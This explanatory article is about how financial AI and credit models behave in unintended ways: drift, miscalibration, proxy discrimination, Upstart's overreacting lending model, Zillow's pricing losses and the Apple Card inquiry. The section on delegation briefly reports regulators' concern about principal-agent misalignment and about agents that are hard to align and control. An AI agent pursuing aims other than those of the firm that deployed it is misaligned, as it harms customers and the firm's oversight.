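# Unintended behaviour of AI systems in financial decisions, and how governance tries to catch it early

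## What is unintended behaviour in a financial AI system?

Banks, insurers and investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, what an insurance policy costs, whether to pay a claim, and which trades and payments go through. Some of these systems are statistical formulas like those lenders have used for decades. Others run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Both kinds can do things nobody at the firm wanted, such as refusing loans to people who would have repaid them or placing orders that no trader chose.

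Unintended behaviour is anything a system does that its designer or deployer did not want, even if the code ran exactly as written. The deployer is the bank, insurer or other firm that uses the system in its decisions, whoever built it.

A model is a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, score or decision, such as a credit score. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as payments or trades rather than only giving an answer. When a model produces a bad number, a clerk or another program still has to act on it, but an agent may have already made a mistaken payment before anyone checks.

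### How a score becomes a decision

A lender wants borrowers who will be profitable over the life of a loan. It cannot measure that when somebody applies, so its analysts choose a target, which is a measurable quantity that a model is built to predict or maximise as a substitute for what the firm wants. In consumer credit, the target is often whether the borrower falls a set number of days behind on payments within the first year or two. The analysts fit the model to records of past loans, and it then estimates each new applicant's probability of default.

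That probability decides nothing until someone picks a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes from approve to refuse. Suppose the lender earns £100 on each loan that is good and loses £900 on each that goes bad. Writing p for the probability of default, the expected profit on one loan is

100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p = 100 − 1,000p

which is above zero as long as p is below 0.10. So the lender approves everybody who scores under 10% and refuses the rest.

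Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. It wrongly refuses a nurse who scores 12% but would have repaid every instalment. It wrongly approves an electrician who scores 6%, then loses his job and stops paying. Neither error shows that the system malfunctioned. Of 100 applicants with a true risk of 12%, about 88 would repay, but the lender refuses them all. It accepted those errors when it chose the 10% cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 15% would let it lend to the nurse, but also to more people who default. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of unintended behaviour. Better evidence would be errors that occur more often than the lender expected, or that affect different people.

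The sum above also depends on the model being calibrated, which means that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among applicants scored at 8%, about 8 in 100 should default. A model can rank applicants correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated, for instance if everyone's true risk is well above the prediction. The lender expects to make £20 on a loan scored at 8%. If 14 in 100 such borrowers default, with no change to the code, it loses £40 a loan instead.

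A common cause of unintended behaviour is drift, a change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and outcome, that makes a model less accurate. For example, the mix of applicants may shift after an advertising campaign aimed at students, or the same sort of applicant may become riskier because rents have gone up.

A model can also behave in unintended ways because an input is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a characteristic the model is not given, such as ethnicity. Where ethnic groups live in different districts, postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, so a model that uses postcodes can score the groups differently.

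### Four things "unintended" can mean

The simplest case is a software fault, where the code does not do what its designers specified. For example, the lender's specification requires refusal at 10% and above, but a programmer reverses the comparison, or an update reaches only some of the servers. A similar fault occurred in 2012 at the American trading firm Knight Capital, when a botched software rollout sent a stream of unwanted orders to the market. Such faults are relatively easy to recognise once someone looks, because they can check the system against its specification.

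A wrong target is harder to spot. The code runs as written, but the quantity the designers chose is a poor proxy for what the firm wants. Suppose a bank wants to catch fraud and builds a model to predict which transactions its investigators will mark as fraudulent. If the investigators spent years looking mainly at transfers to a few countries, they found most of their fraud there, and the model will send them back to the same places. It may predict their decisions very well, and a test that measures success by those decisions will then pass it, because the test does not check how much fraud the investigators missed.

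In other cases, the system works as designed but in conditions nobody planned for. A credit model fitted to ten years of low interest rates and steady employment has no data on how its borrowers behave when both change at once. The lending platform Upstart had this type of problem when economic conditions changed. The lack of planning doesn't excuse the firm, because a rise in interest rates is foreseeable.

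Unintended behaviour can also arise when people use a system differently than its designers planned. A loan officer with only four minutes per file may base the whole decision on a score meant as one input. A lender may use a model built for credit cards to price car loans. Plaintiffs suing over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, allege that an insurer used the tool's forecasts as grounds to stop paying. Testing the model alone will not reveal this kind of problem, because the fault is in the office procedures.

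It is hard to establish how often each of these happens in finance. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents in every industry. From their review of earlier research, they report a growing view that AI failures are rarely purely technical, and that poor documentation leads to failures when firms apply models in contexts they weren't intended for. That supports taking unplanned conditions and unplanned use as seriously as bugs. But this finding comes from the earlier research rather than a count of the articles, so it doesn't show what proportion of failures at banks or insurers has each cause.

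Real cases also mix the four. For example, a model may drift when the staff who were supposed to question its output have stopped doing so. A single label would be a bit artificial there, and it is more useful to ask which comparison would have exposed the problem: code against specification, target against purpose, present conditions against past ones, or actual use against planned use.

### How far firms have handed decisions over

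*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026, gives the fullest recent figures for the United Kingdom. The Bank of England ran the survey jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% reported using AI.

In DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), only 105 firms completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. Most of the agents advise a person, who then makes the decision. The shares below overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

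| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types. About 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments. The share was at most 9% each for executing trades, initiating payments and approving customer outcomes, even including plans for the coming year.

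The 9% figure covers only agents, so it doesn't mean that people approve nearly every trade and loan. Trading algorithms and automatic credit scoring were making decisions without human approval long before anyone built an agent on a language model, and a firm can use both without being counted in that figure. For agents, the table shows that a good deal depends on how staff treat the advice they get. It also shows that nearly half of these firms already let some agents act within set rules, where the quality of the rules matters more than how attentive anyone is at the time.

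The trend over time is less certain than the headline suggests. The share of firms using AI was 75% in the 2024 survey and 58% in 2022. Quinn's *Bank of England Survey Finds 75% of FS Firms Now Use AI* reported at the time that the 2024 survey covered 118 firms, but the respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since. *AI In Financial Services* (2026), an article on the legal directory site The Legal 500, repeats the warning that the comparison needs care and adds that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Some of the eleven-point rise may come from different firms answering. Large firms also account for much of the system count. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, meaning important to the business or its customers, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And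 FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a lower international figure for agents, with 52% of industry respondents adopting agentic AI. More than half of them (29% of all respondents) were still piloting it. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). The gap between 52% and the British 80% is weak evidence that British firms are ahead, because it is probably due partly to who answered, and perhaps to what each firm counted as an agent.

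In the full British survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. DIGIT reports that only around half had ongoing monitoring, and about the same share periodically reviewed their systems. Drift appears after launch, so a firm without either could have a thorough policy but no routine way to notice that its scores no longer meant what they used to.

### Whose intention counts

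Firms often use AI systems they did not build. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the British survey and 53% of the highly material ones. The vendor that builds a model, the bank that deploys it and the customer who bears the result want different things. The vendor wants a product that predicts well across all its clients, while the bank wants a loan book within its own risk limits and the law. Suppose the vendor issues an update that improves accuracy on average but worsens it for the self-employed, who make up half of one bank's borrowers. Under the definition above, this counts as unintended behaviour because the bank, as the deployer, did not want it, even though the vendor got what it intended.

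British regulators also hold the deployer responsible. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, it repeated there that firms using AI-supported tools remain responsible for what happens to consumers. The regulator's message, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises it, is that a firm cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models. On 30 October the FCA and three other British regulators issued a joint statement on personal agents, which make purchases and deal with businesses on a user's behalf. According to the Legal 500 article, the regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

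This settles who answers for a failure, but it doesn't help the deployer understand the system. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of surveyed firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI built in-house, compared with 24% for AI from suppliers. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. *An eye on AI in financial services*, an account of a global survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes unresolved friction between firms and vendors over accountability, even though the regulatory standard places it on the firms. The deployer's intention is the one that counts, but the deployer is often poorly placed to check whether the system fits it.

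Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in a speech published on 11 November 2026 that delegating work to AI agents carries an old risk, "principal-agent misalignment". The committee watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Misalignment arises when the agent doing a task pursues something other than what the principal, who delegated it, wanted. This is a problem familiar to economists, and fund managers and brokers posed it well before software did. The Legal 500 notes that Hall stressed governance, transparency and accountability and did not call for new regulations.

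Two awkward cases remain. The first is harm that the deployer wanted. If an insurer decides to charge loyal customers more and its pricing model does so, the behaviour is intended, and the customers' complaint is a matter for consumer law. The second is behaviour that the deployer never thought about, such as how a bank's model treats people who have recently moved house. A reasonable test is whether the bank would have stopped the behaviour had it known beforehand. An honest answer is hard to get afterwards, particularly if the fault made money, so firms have good reason to write down their intentions before launch. The FCA's examples of good practice include setting a clear risk appetite, a statement of how much risk of which kinds the firm will accept. The National Law Review reports that the FCA also found firms that had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance arrangements.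 If a firm skipped that step, there may be no record of its intentions to compare with what happened.

### What makes financial decisions high-stakes

A loan officer with poor judgement harms only the applicants they handle, but a flawed model can affect everyone who applies to the lender. If a lender receives 500,000 applications a year, a rise of one percentage point in wrongful refusals means 5,000 more people wrongly refused. Those people are likely to resemble one another, because the model errs in the same way each time. If several lenders buy the same model, applying elsewhere may not help them.

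Errors can also spread through a system. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes financial AI as a chain in which one output triggers further automated steps, such as blocking a transaction or rebalancing a portfolio, with few chances for a person to intervene. Small deviations can spread down the chain and then persist because the system reuses its own earlier outputs as data. The survey is mostly about deliberate attacks, but an honest mistake in an update would spread the same way.

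In markets, harm can also spread quickly through other firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Financial Policy Committee's concern that many agents responding to similar information, or interacting across institutions, could amplify price swings and strains on liquidity, the ease with which firms can find cash or buyers. Each agent might be doing what its owner wanted, and the harm would come from all of them selling at once. So far this is a warning about what could happen. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups.

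In lending, by contrast, the evidence arrives slowly or not at all. A loan may take a year or more to go bad, so the lender learns about the electrician late. It never learns about the nurse, because she got no loan and there is no repayment record to prove the refusal wrong. When the analysts fit the next version of the model to past loans, people like her will be missing from the data, so a mistaken refusal can survive several rounds of updating.

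The nurse doesn't learn of it either. She knows that the lender refused her, but not how it scored others in her position, so she can't tell whether the lender would stand by the refusal or whether it came from a fault. A motorist who gets an inflated insurance quote has a similar problem, because the screen doesn't show what the insurer offered the neighbours. Firms and regulators rely partly on complaints to discover errors, and people seldom complain about a mistake they can't see. By contrast, a trading firm whose algorithm buys at absurd prices will usually find out the same day from its own accounts.

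## Why do credit models go wrong when conditions change?

A credit model fitted to past loans becomes less accurate when the economy changes. A lender can deal with this by updating the model very often, but the model may then react to changes that are temporary or only noise in the data. This happened at Upstart, an American lending platform, in the summer of 2025.

### Upstart's third quarter

Upstart's models assess applicants for more than 100 banks and credit unions, and for investors who fund the loans. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Upstart (2025) reported that 91% of its loans went through with no human involvement on its side. It had launched Model 22, a new version of its lending model, in May. On its August results call, Upstart (2025) attributed most of a one-quarter rise in conversion from 19% to 24% to Model 22.

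Conversion is the number of loans made divided by the number of genuine requests for a rate. If 1,000 people ask what a loan would cost them and 239 end up with one, conversion is 23.9%. Conversion is lower than the approval rate because some people turn down the offer they get. So a model can reduce conversion by refusing more people or by quoting higher interest rates.

Upstart also publishes the Upstart Macro Index, which it describes as an estimate of how much the economy is raising defaults on its loans, relative to a fixed long-run baseline (Upstart, 2026). An index of 1.25 means defaults are 25% above the baseline. The company regularly recalibrates its lending model using its latest estimate of economic conditions, and the published index is a close proxy for that estimate. When the index rises, the model predicts more defaults from the same applicants.

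The index rose in July and August 2025, and Upstart's executives explained the consequences to investors on a call on 4 November (*UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Sanjay Datta, the chief financial officer, said the index had risen by almost 0.2 points before subsiding. Applications grew by over 30% in the quarter to more than two million, the most in over three years, but conversion fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Dave Girouard, then chief executive, said the model had approved slightly fewer people, charged slightly higher rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. The refusals were concentrated among weaker applicants, while the strongest still got offers at higher rates.

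Upstart made 428,056 loans at a conversion rate of 20.6%, which implies about 2.08 million requests. At 23.9%, it would have made about 497,000 loans, or 69,000 more. This probably overstates the model's effect, because Upstart's marketing had brought in some people who were less likely to qualify. Upstart also started counting requests for home loans that quarter, which it says lowers conversion by less than half a percentage point. Even so, tens of thousands of people probably went without a loan they would have had in the spring.

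The number of loans still rose by 15% on the previous quarter because so many more people applied. Anyone watching only the volume of lending would have seen healthy growth.

### How a small change in predicted risk cuts approvals

Suppose a lender's applicants have predicted default risks spread evenly from 0% to 20%, and the lender approves only those below 10%, which is half of them. The lender then decides the economy has worsened and multiplies every prediction by 1.1. An applicant who scored 9.5% now scores 10.45% and is refused. The lender now approves only applicants whose original score was below about 9.1% (10% ÷ 1.1), or about 45% of the total (9.1 ÷ 20).

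| Change to every prediction | Original score at which refusals begin | Share approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down by a tenth | 11.1% | 56% |
| None | 10.0% | 50% |
| Up by a twentieth | 9.5% | 48% |
| Up by a tenth | 9.1% | 45% |
| Up by a fifth | 8.3% | 42% |

The effect is bigger if more applicants are close to the cut-off. If predictions are spread evenly from 5% to 15%, the lender again starts by approving half of applicants, but the same increase of a tenth reduces the share approved to 41%.

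If the Upstart index rose from 1.4 to 1.6, for example, every prediction would rise by about 14%, and approvals in the table's evenly spread population would fall by an eighth. Upstart's conversion fell by about a seventh. The two falls are similar partly by coincidence, since real applicants aren't evenly spread and more expensive loans put some people off. But the comparison shows that a rise of 0.2 in the index, which Girouard called modest, could cause a fall of this size.

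Multiplying every score by 1.1 leaves the applicants in the same order, so a test that checks only ranking will give the same result even if the increase was a mistake that left the model miscalibrated. Upstart tracks both ranking and calibration. Paul Gu, then its chief technology officer, told investors that its ranking measure was the highest it had ever been. That may well be true, but it has little bearing on whether the model was refusing too many people.

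### Why the model reacted too strongly

Gu attributed the tightening partly to real economic volatility, and partly to the model's design and to sampling variance, the random error in any estimate based on a limited number of cases.

Upstart designed its system to detect changes in credit quality quickly. Lenders usually judge credit quality from charge-offs, the loans they have given up collecting, but Gu said that in car lending a charge-off can come 180 days after the first missed payment. The mix of borrowers also changes in the meantime, which makes it hard to tell whether people are defaulting more often or the lender is attracting different people. Upstart's system instead looks at the latest repayments while holding constant the thousands of variables it uses to assess borrowers. Gu claimed this can reveal a general worsening in credit quality three to six months before the usual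 figures would, but conceded that it can also make the system "a little overly responsive".

Sampling variance is a problem even for Upstart, which has 98 million recorded repayments, because most of them contain no information about last month. Gu also pointed out that Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the American population. Suppose a lender has 1,000 recent loans with a true default risk of 8%. It should expect 80 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 8.6, so roughly one batch in six will have 89 or more by chance. A lender that treated 89 defaults as a measure of the true risk would conclude that risk had risen by about a tenth. In the example above, it would cut approvals from 50% to 45% even though the true risk had not changed.

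Gu said that his team had found ways to reduce this measurement error by about half, and that the company expected this to cut unwanted month-to-month swings in conversion by about 50%. He did not explain the method. Halving a sampling error by adding data alone takes four times as many loans, so Upstart presumably changed how it processes the data it has. One common method is to average over a longer period. Averaging over four months instead of one roughly halves the noise, but a real downturn then takes four months to show up in full. Some methods do better than this, and Upstart may have found one. But reducing false alarms generally means detecting real changes later, so investors would need to know how quickly the model now responds to them before calling the change an improvement.

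Another cause of the tightening was that borrowers were repaying their loans faster, according to Datta. The company regarded this as encouraging, and it is usually a good sign about borrowers' finances. But someone who clears a three-year loan after one year pays less interest, and the lender relies on interest from good borrowers to cover its losses on bad ones. The model therefore produced higher rates.

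The most recent index values are also the least settled. Upstart (2026) first published a value of 1.46 for April 2026, then revised it to 1.43 a month later (Upstart, 2026). The revision is small compared with a rise of 0.2, but lenders have to use the first estimate because the better one arrives later. In March 2026, Upstart (2026) also restated past values under a new method and reported that the restated index had generally declined over the previous nine months, a period that includes the summer of 2025. A general decline could still include a rise in July and August, but the restated figures are consistent with the view that the rise was brief and did not signal a lasting deterioration.

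It is harder to say whether the swings have halved. MarketBeat's *Upstart Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that lending grew by 23% in the second quarter of 2026 despite a higher reading of economic risk. This is mildly encouraging, but volume also depends on marketing and funding, as the summer of 2025 showed. Upstart's (2026) highlights for the third quarter of 2026 include volume and revenue but no conversion rate.

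### "Exactly as it was designed"

On the November call, Girouard said in his prepared remarks that the model was behaving "exactly as it was designed". But when an analyst asked how a weak forecast fitted with strong demand, he said the model was "maybe overreacting".

These can both be true. The first is about whether the code met its specification, and nobody has pointed to a bug. The second is about whether the response was proportionate to the change in the economy. Upstart wanted its model to tighten when risk rose, but it did not want the part of the tightening that came from measurement error, which Gu called "unwanted variance". So at least some of what happened was unintended. How much is unclear, because an expected halving of future swings doesn't mean that half of this fall in conversion was a mistake.

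The executives did not entirely agree about this. When an analyst suggested that the model had produced a false negative, meaning here that it had treated good loans as bad ones, Girouard rejected the term. A few minutes later, Gu said that with hindsight you could call it "a bit of a false negative", though he still thought reacting had been correct given the signals at the time. Gu's view seems better, because a decision can be reasonable on the available evidence and still turn out wrong, and the company learns more if it admits when that happens.

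Girouard also argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts, because Upstart's model had since reverted. For the lender from the first section, which earns £100 on a good loan and loses £900 on a bad one, the two mistakes cost nearly the same. If it wrongly raises every prediction by a tenth, it turns away people whose true risk is between 9.1% and 10%, and misses out on an average profit of about £4.50 each. If risk really does rise by a tenth and the lender does nothing, it lends to people whose true risk is now between 10% and 11%, and loses an average of about £5 on each. Timing favours Girouard's argument, since a lender can relax its criteria next month but may have to carry a bad loan for years. Upstart earns most of its revenue from fees, so too much caution hurts it quickly, while the banks and investors who hold most of the loans have more to fear from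 defaults. Applicants who needed money in August are not helped by the model having reverted by November.

Upstart's managers chose not to step in. "In our view, the model is always right," Girouard said, adding that they don't overrule it. There is a decent case for this policy, because managers who have promised investors a certain revenue would be tempted to loosen the rules whenever they were about to miss it, which would make the loans worse. But the policy also removes one way to stop an overreaction in progress. The remaining safeguard is to check the model's calibration and fix the method, as Upstart's engineers did during the quarter. They seem to have been the first to work on the problem. Investors heard about its effect on lending on 4 November, and there is no sign that any applicant or regulator spotted it earlier.

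Outsiders would have struggled to tell whether Upstart's model was wrong. One analyst on the call said that virtually every lender he covered had reported good volumes and improving credit that quarter, and asked whether Upstart could see why its model's results differed. Gu answered that other lenders' figures were backward-looking, so it was not surprising for Upstart to reach the opposite conclusion at times. He added that he did not think one particular segment of borrowers explained the difference. His answer is plausible, but a company whose model was wrong could give the same answer, and it takes several months of repayments to find out whether the model was right.

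### The share price and the lawsuit

Upstart's shares fell 14.8% overnight, from $46.24 at the close before the announcement to $39.38 at the next morning's open, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). They ended that day at $41.75, down 9.7%. As well as the model, investors were reacting to a lower revenue forecast for the year and to loan originations of $2.9 billion, when analysts had expected $3.3 billion. John Hecht of the investment bank Jefferies called the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. Upstart's profit, however, was about three times what analysts had predicted.

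On 7 April 2026 the investor Anthony Dunn sued Upstart and four of its executives in federal court in California, on behalf of people who bought its securities between 14 May and 4 November 2025. Dunn's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) alleges that Model 22 "frequently overreacted" to bad economic signals, and that the executives knew this, or recklessly ignored it, while they praised the model's accuracy. The complaint quotes nothing from inside the company to support "frequently", and the executives' statements on the November call concern a single episode.

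The complaint is stronger on timing. On 5 August, more than a month into the quarter in which its model was tightening, Upstart raised its 2025 revenue forecast from about $1.01 billion to $1.055 billion. It cut the forecast to $1.035 billion in November. Banking Dive notes that three of the executives sold shares worth about $15 million in total during the period the suit covers. Dunn also relies on a remark by Gu that the company was "knowingly making a choice with our model" to be more conservative early in the quarter. The remark could mean that managers deliberately tightened the rules, or only that they left the model alone as it tightened. If they tightened the rules themselves, the caution was intended and the failure was in what they told investors. The second reading fits better with the rest of the call, where the executives describe the model as responding to signals.

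An earlier suit, from 2022, also concerned a negative effect on conversion, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Shareholders brought both suits. Dunn's case will depend on what the executives knew and disclosed, so even if he wins, the result would not establish how many borrowers the model wrongly refused.

### Why lenders learn slowly from their mistakes

Upstart said several times in November that its credit performance was exceptional. A well-run lender would have strong repayment, but so would one that had turned away too many people, because its remaining borrowers would be safer than it thought. Good repayment alone therefore doesn't show that tightening lending standards was justified. It is more useful to compare the defaults the model predicted with those that occurred.

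In the example with the cut-off at 10%, suppose the lender has wrongly raised every prediction by a tenth. The people it still approves have an average predicted risk of 5% and an average true risk of about 4.5%. Out of 10,000 loans, it expects 500 defaults and gets about 455, a gap that chance would seldom produce. So the lender can detect this error from its approved loans if it has enough of them and waits for them to mature, but by then the economy may have changed again.

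Some errors never show up in approved loans. Suppose the model gives people who recently became self-employed a 12% risk of default when their true risk is 8%. The lender refuses all of them, so, as with the nurse in the first section, it never gets repayment records that contradict the 12%. If the model instead predicts 8% when the true risk is 12%, the lender approves 1,000 of these people, expects 80 defaults, gets about 120 and corrects the model. Because the lender finds the predictions that were too generous but misses many that were too harsh, the errors that remain after several rounds of refitting will tend to be wrongful refusals.

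A lender that tightens its criteria in a downturn stops lending to applicants near its cut-off, so it gathers no evidence on how they cope with a downturn. When the next one arrives, it will have the least data on the people it is least sure about.

One way to fill the gap is for the lender to approve a random sample of people it would normally refuse. Suppose it picks 1,000 applicants with predicted risks from 10% to 12%, averaging 11%. If the model is right, about 110 will default and the lender will lose about £10 per loan, or £10,000 in total. If their true risk is only 9%, about 90 will default and it will make £10,000. The difference of 20 defaults is about two standard deviations, so the lender could usually tell which risk estimate is right. The experiment is cheap for a lender that handles 500,000 applications a year, but it means deliberately lending to people who, if the model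 is right, are more likely than usual to default.

A lender can also buy records from a credit reference agency to see whether the people it refused repaid loans from other firms. Those loans may have had different rates and terms, and people whom every lender refused have no such record. A cheaper option is to estimate the missing outcomes statistically from approved applicants who look similar. This assumes that refused and approved applicants with the same recorded details behave alike, which the lender doesn't know.

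### Zillow's home-buying programme

An older American case involves house prices rather than loans, but the forecasting problem is similar. In 2018 the property website Zillow launched Zillow Offers, a programme that bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. To decide what to pay, the company had to predict each home's resale price months in advance.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November it announced it was closing its home-buying programme. It reduced the value of the homes on its books by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the following quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices were far more unpredictable than the company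 had anticipated.

The errors were modest relative to the price of a house. Spread over the homes bought that quarter, $304 million is about $31,000 each. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reported that Zillow was looking to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each on average. So an overestimate of around 8% was enough to cause this damage, because the company was buying thousands of houses at once and reselling them on a thin margin.

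Zillow had trouble with capacity as well as forecasting. When it stopped signing new purchase contracts in October 2021, it blamed a backlog of renovations and limited capacity. In its November results, it also attributed a shortfall in home sales revenue to capacity constraints, which partly supports this explanation. The capacity and forecasting problems are connected, because a house that waits longer for renovation sells later, so the company has to predict its price further ahead. ZDNET's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reported that Zillow had found it too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead, and that the business would have needed too much capital.

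A buyer in Zillow's position can also overpay for most of the homes it buys even when its model is unbiased, a problem the company did not mention in its announcement. If half its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, its estimates are right on average, but owners who know roughly what their homes are worth will mostly accept the high offers. Lenders face a version of this problem when a borrower compares several quotes and picks the lender that has most underestimated the risk.

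Zillow discovered its losses itself within months. It owned the houses, so each overestimate stayed on its books until it sold the property or wrote down the value. It had much less reason to notice offers that were too low, because when an owner refused one, Zillow lost a profitable purchase but recorded no loss.

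## How do models discriminate without being told to?

American lenders are not allowed to use an applicant's race or sex to decide on a loan, and their credit models normally receive neither as an input. A model can still reject applicants from one group far more often than those from another, because other inputs act as proxies for race or sex.

### How a model rebuilds what it was not given

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The model's inputs include each applicant's district and the college they attended, but not their group. Of the applicants who live in the north of the city, 120 belong to group B and 80 to group A. So an applicant from the north has a 60% probability of belonging to group B, compared with 20% for applicants in general.

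Now suppose that half of group B and a tenth of group A went to one of a few local colleges, and that these shares are the same in the north as elsewhere. Then 60 of the northerners in group B and 8 of those in group A went to a local college. An applicant who lives in the north and went to one of these colleges therefore has an 88% chance (60 ÷ 68) of belonging to group B.

A lending model can discriminate without being told to because analysts fit it to past loans, and the fitting procedure gives weight to any input that helps to predict default. Suppose that 11% of group B and 6% of group A defaulted in the past, and that the difference arose because group B had smaller savings, which the lender doesn't record. District and college don't affect default, but northerners from the local colleges have a default rate of 10.4% because nearly all of them belong to group B. Every other combination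 of district and college has a rate below 9%. If the lender refuses applicants whose predicted default rate is above 10%, it refuses only the northerners from the local colleges, who make up 30% of group B and 1% of group A.

The 1% are eight people whose true risk is 6% and whom the lender refuses because they resemble group B. The lender also refuses people in group B who have plenty of savings. If it recorded savings, district and college would no longer be useful to the model, so collecting a better input can do more good than deleting a suspicious one. Deleting the district would also end the refusals in this example, but a real model may have hundreds of other inputs that carry the same information.

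Upstart estimates race to check its lending for fairness. Its *2025 Access to Credit Report* explains that the company collects no demographic information, so it uses surname and location instead. A lending model with access to the same two fields could pick up much of the same information.

The records can also be skewed. The New York State Department of Financial Services notes in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) that payday lenders don't typically report the loans that customers repay, while unpaid ones frequently appear in credit reports. People who depend on payday loans therefore look riskier in their credit reports than they are. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) separates disparities that come from biased decisions in the training data from those that come from real differences in the predictive variables. Engineers may be able to correct for biased records,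 but adjusting a model can't change real differences between applicants, such as how much they have saved.

### The adverse impact ratio

A common first check for discrimination is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the approval rate of the group with the highest rate. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 customarily prompts a closer look. This "four-fifths rule" comes from employment guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978.

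The ratio of two groups' approval rates doesn't show why the rates differ. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with strong credit records and 50% of those with weak ones, whatever their group. If three-quarters of group A have strong records but only a quarter of group B do, the lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The ratio is 0.75 even though the lender treats people with similar records alike.

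*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) examined American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that controlling for applicants' recorded characteristics cut the raw racial and ethnic gaps in refusals by roughly half. Illegal discrimination could explain part of the remaining gaps. The controls also need some scrutiny, because the study found that the standard measures of risk (credit score, income and down payment) are a particularly large obstacle for minority applicants.

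A ratio of approval rates above 0.8 does not rule out discrimination. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.92, but it refuses the second group five times as often. Priest (2026) notes in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* that the four-fifths rule itself allows smaller differences to count as adverse impact. In small samples, a ratio below 0.8 may be due to chance. If a branch approves 16 of 20 applicants from one group and 12 of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

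Approval rates also don't reflect the interest rate or the size of the loan. Loan size was the main complaint in the best-known American dispute about a credit algorithm.

### The Apple Card complaints

Apple launched a credit card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, the bank that decided who got the card and on what terms. In November the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Banking Dive quotes him as saying, "It's not a gender-discrimination intent but it is a gender-discrimination outcome." A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's.

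The New York State Department of Financial Services examined Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It used regression analysis, which compares outcomes while holding other recorded factors constant, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. In its 2021 report, the department concluded that there was no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or not. When asked about individual complainants, Goldman could explain each decision by factors such as credit score, debts and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

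The department did criticise the bank's transparency and customer service. Hansson complained that a customer service agent couldn't explain the difference in limits, and customers had to wait six months before appealing. The bank had launched the card under deadline pressure and seemed unprepared for results that would surprise people. Within days of the complaints, it raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait.

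The department's finding is fairly convincing on whether women and men with similar credit records were treated differently, because a sample that large should reveal any substantial difference. But holding credit history constant hides any disadvantage that works through credit history. If mortgages and older cards tend to be in the husband's name, wives will have thinner records, and a comparison of women and men with equal records won't count that. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can still perpetuate inequality. It published no estimates from the regression, so outsiders can't see how similar the results were. The finding doesn't directly contradict Hansson, because he was comparing two people with shared finances, while the department compared strangers with similar records.

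Customers raised the alarm here, and they could do so only because spouses can see each other's offers.

### Earnest and the college default rate

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Earnest denies the allegations in the settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the state Attorney General's Office. The account below is the state's, and no court has tested it.

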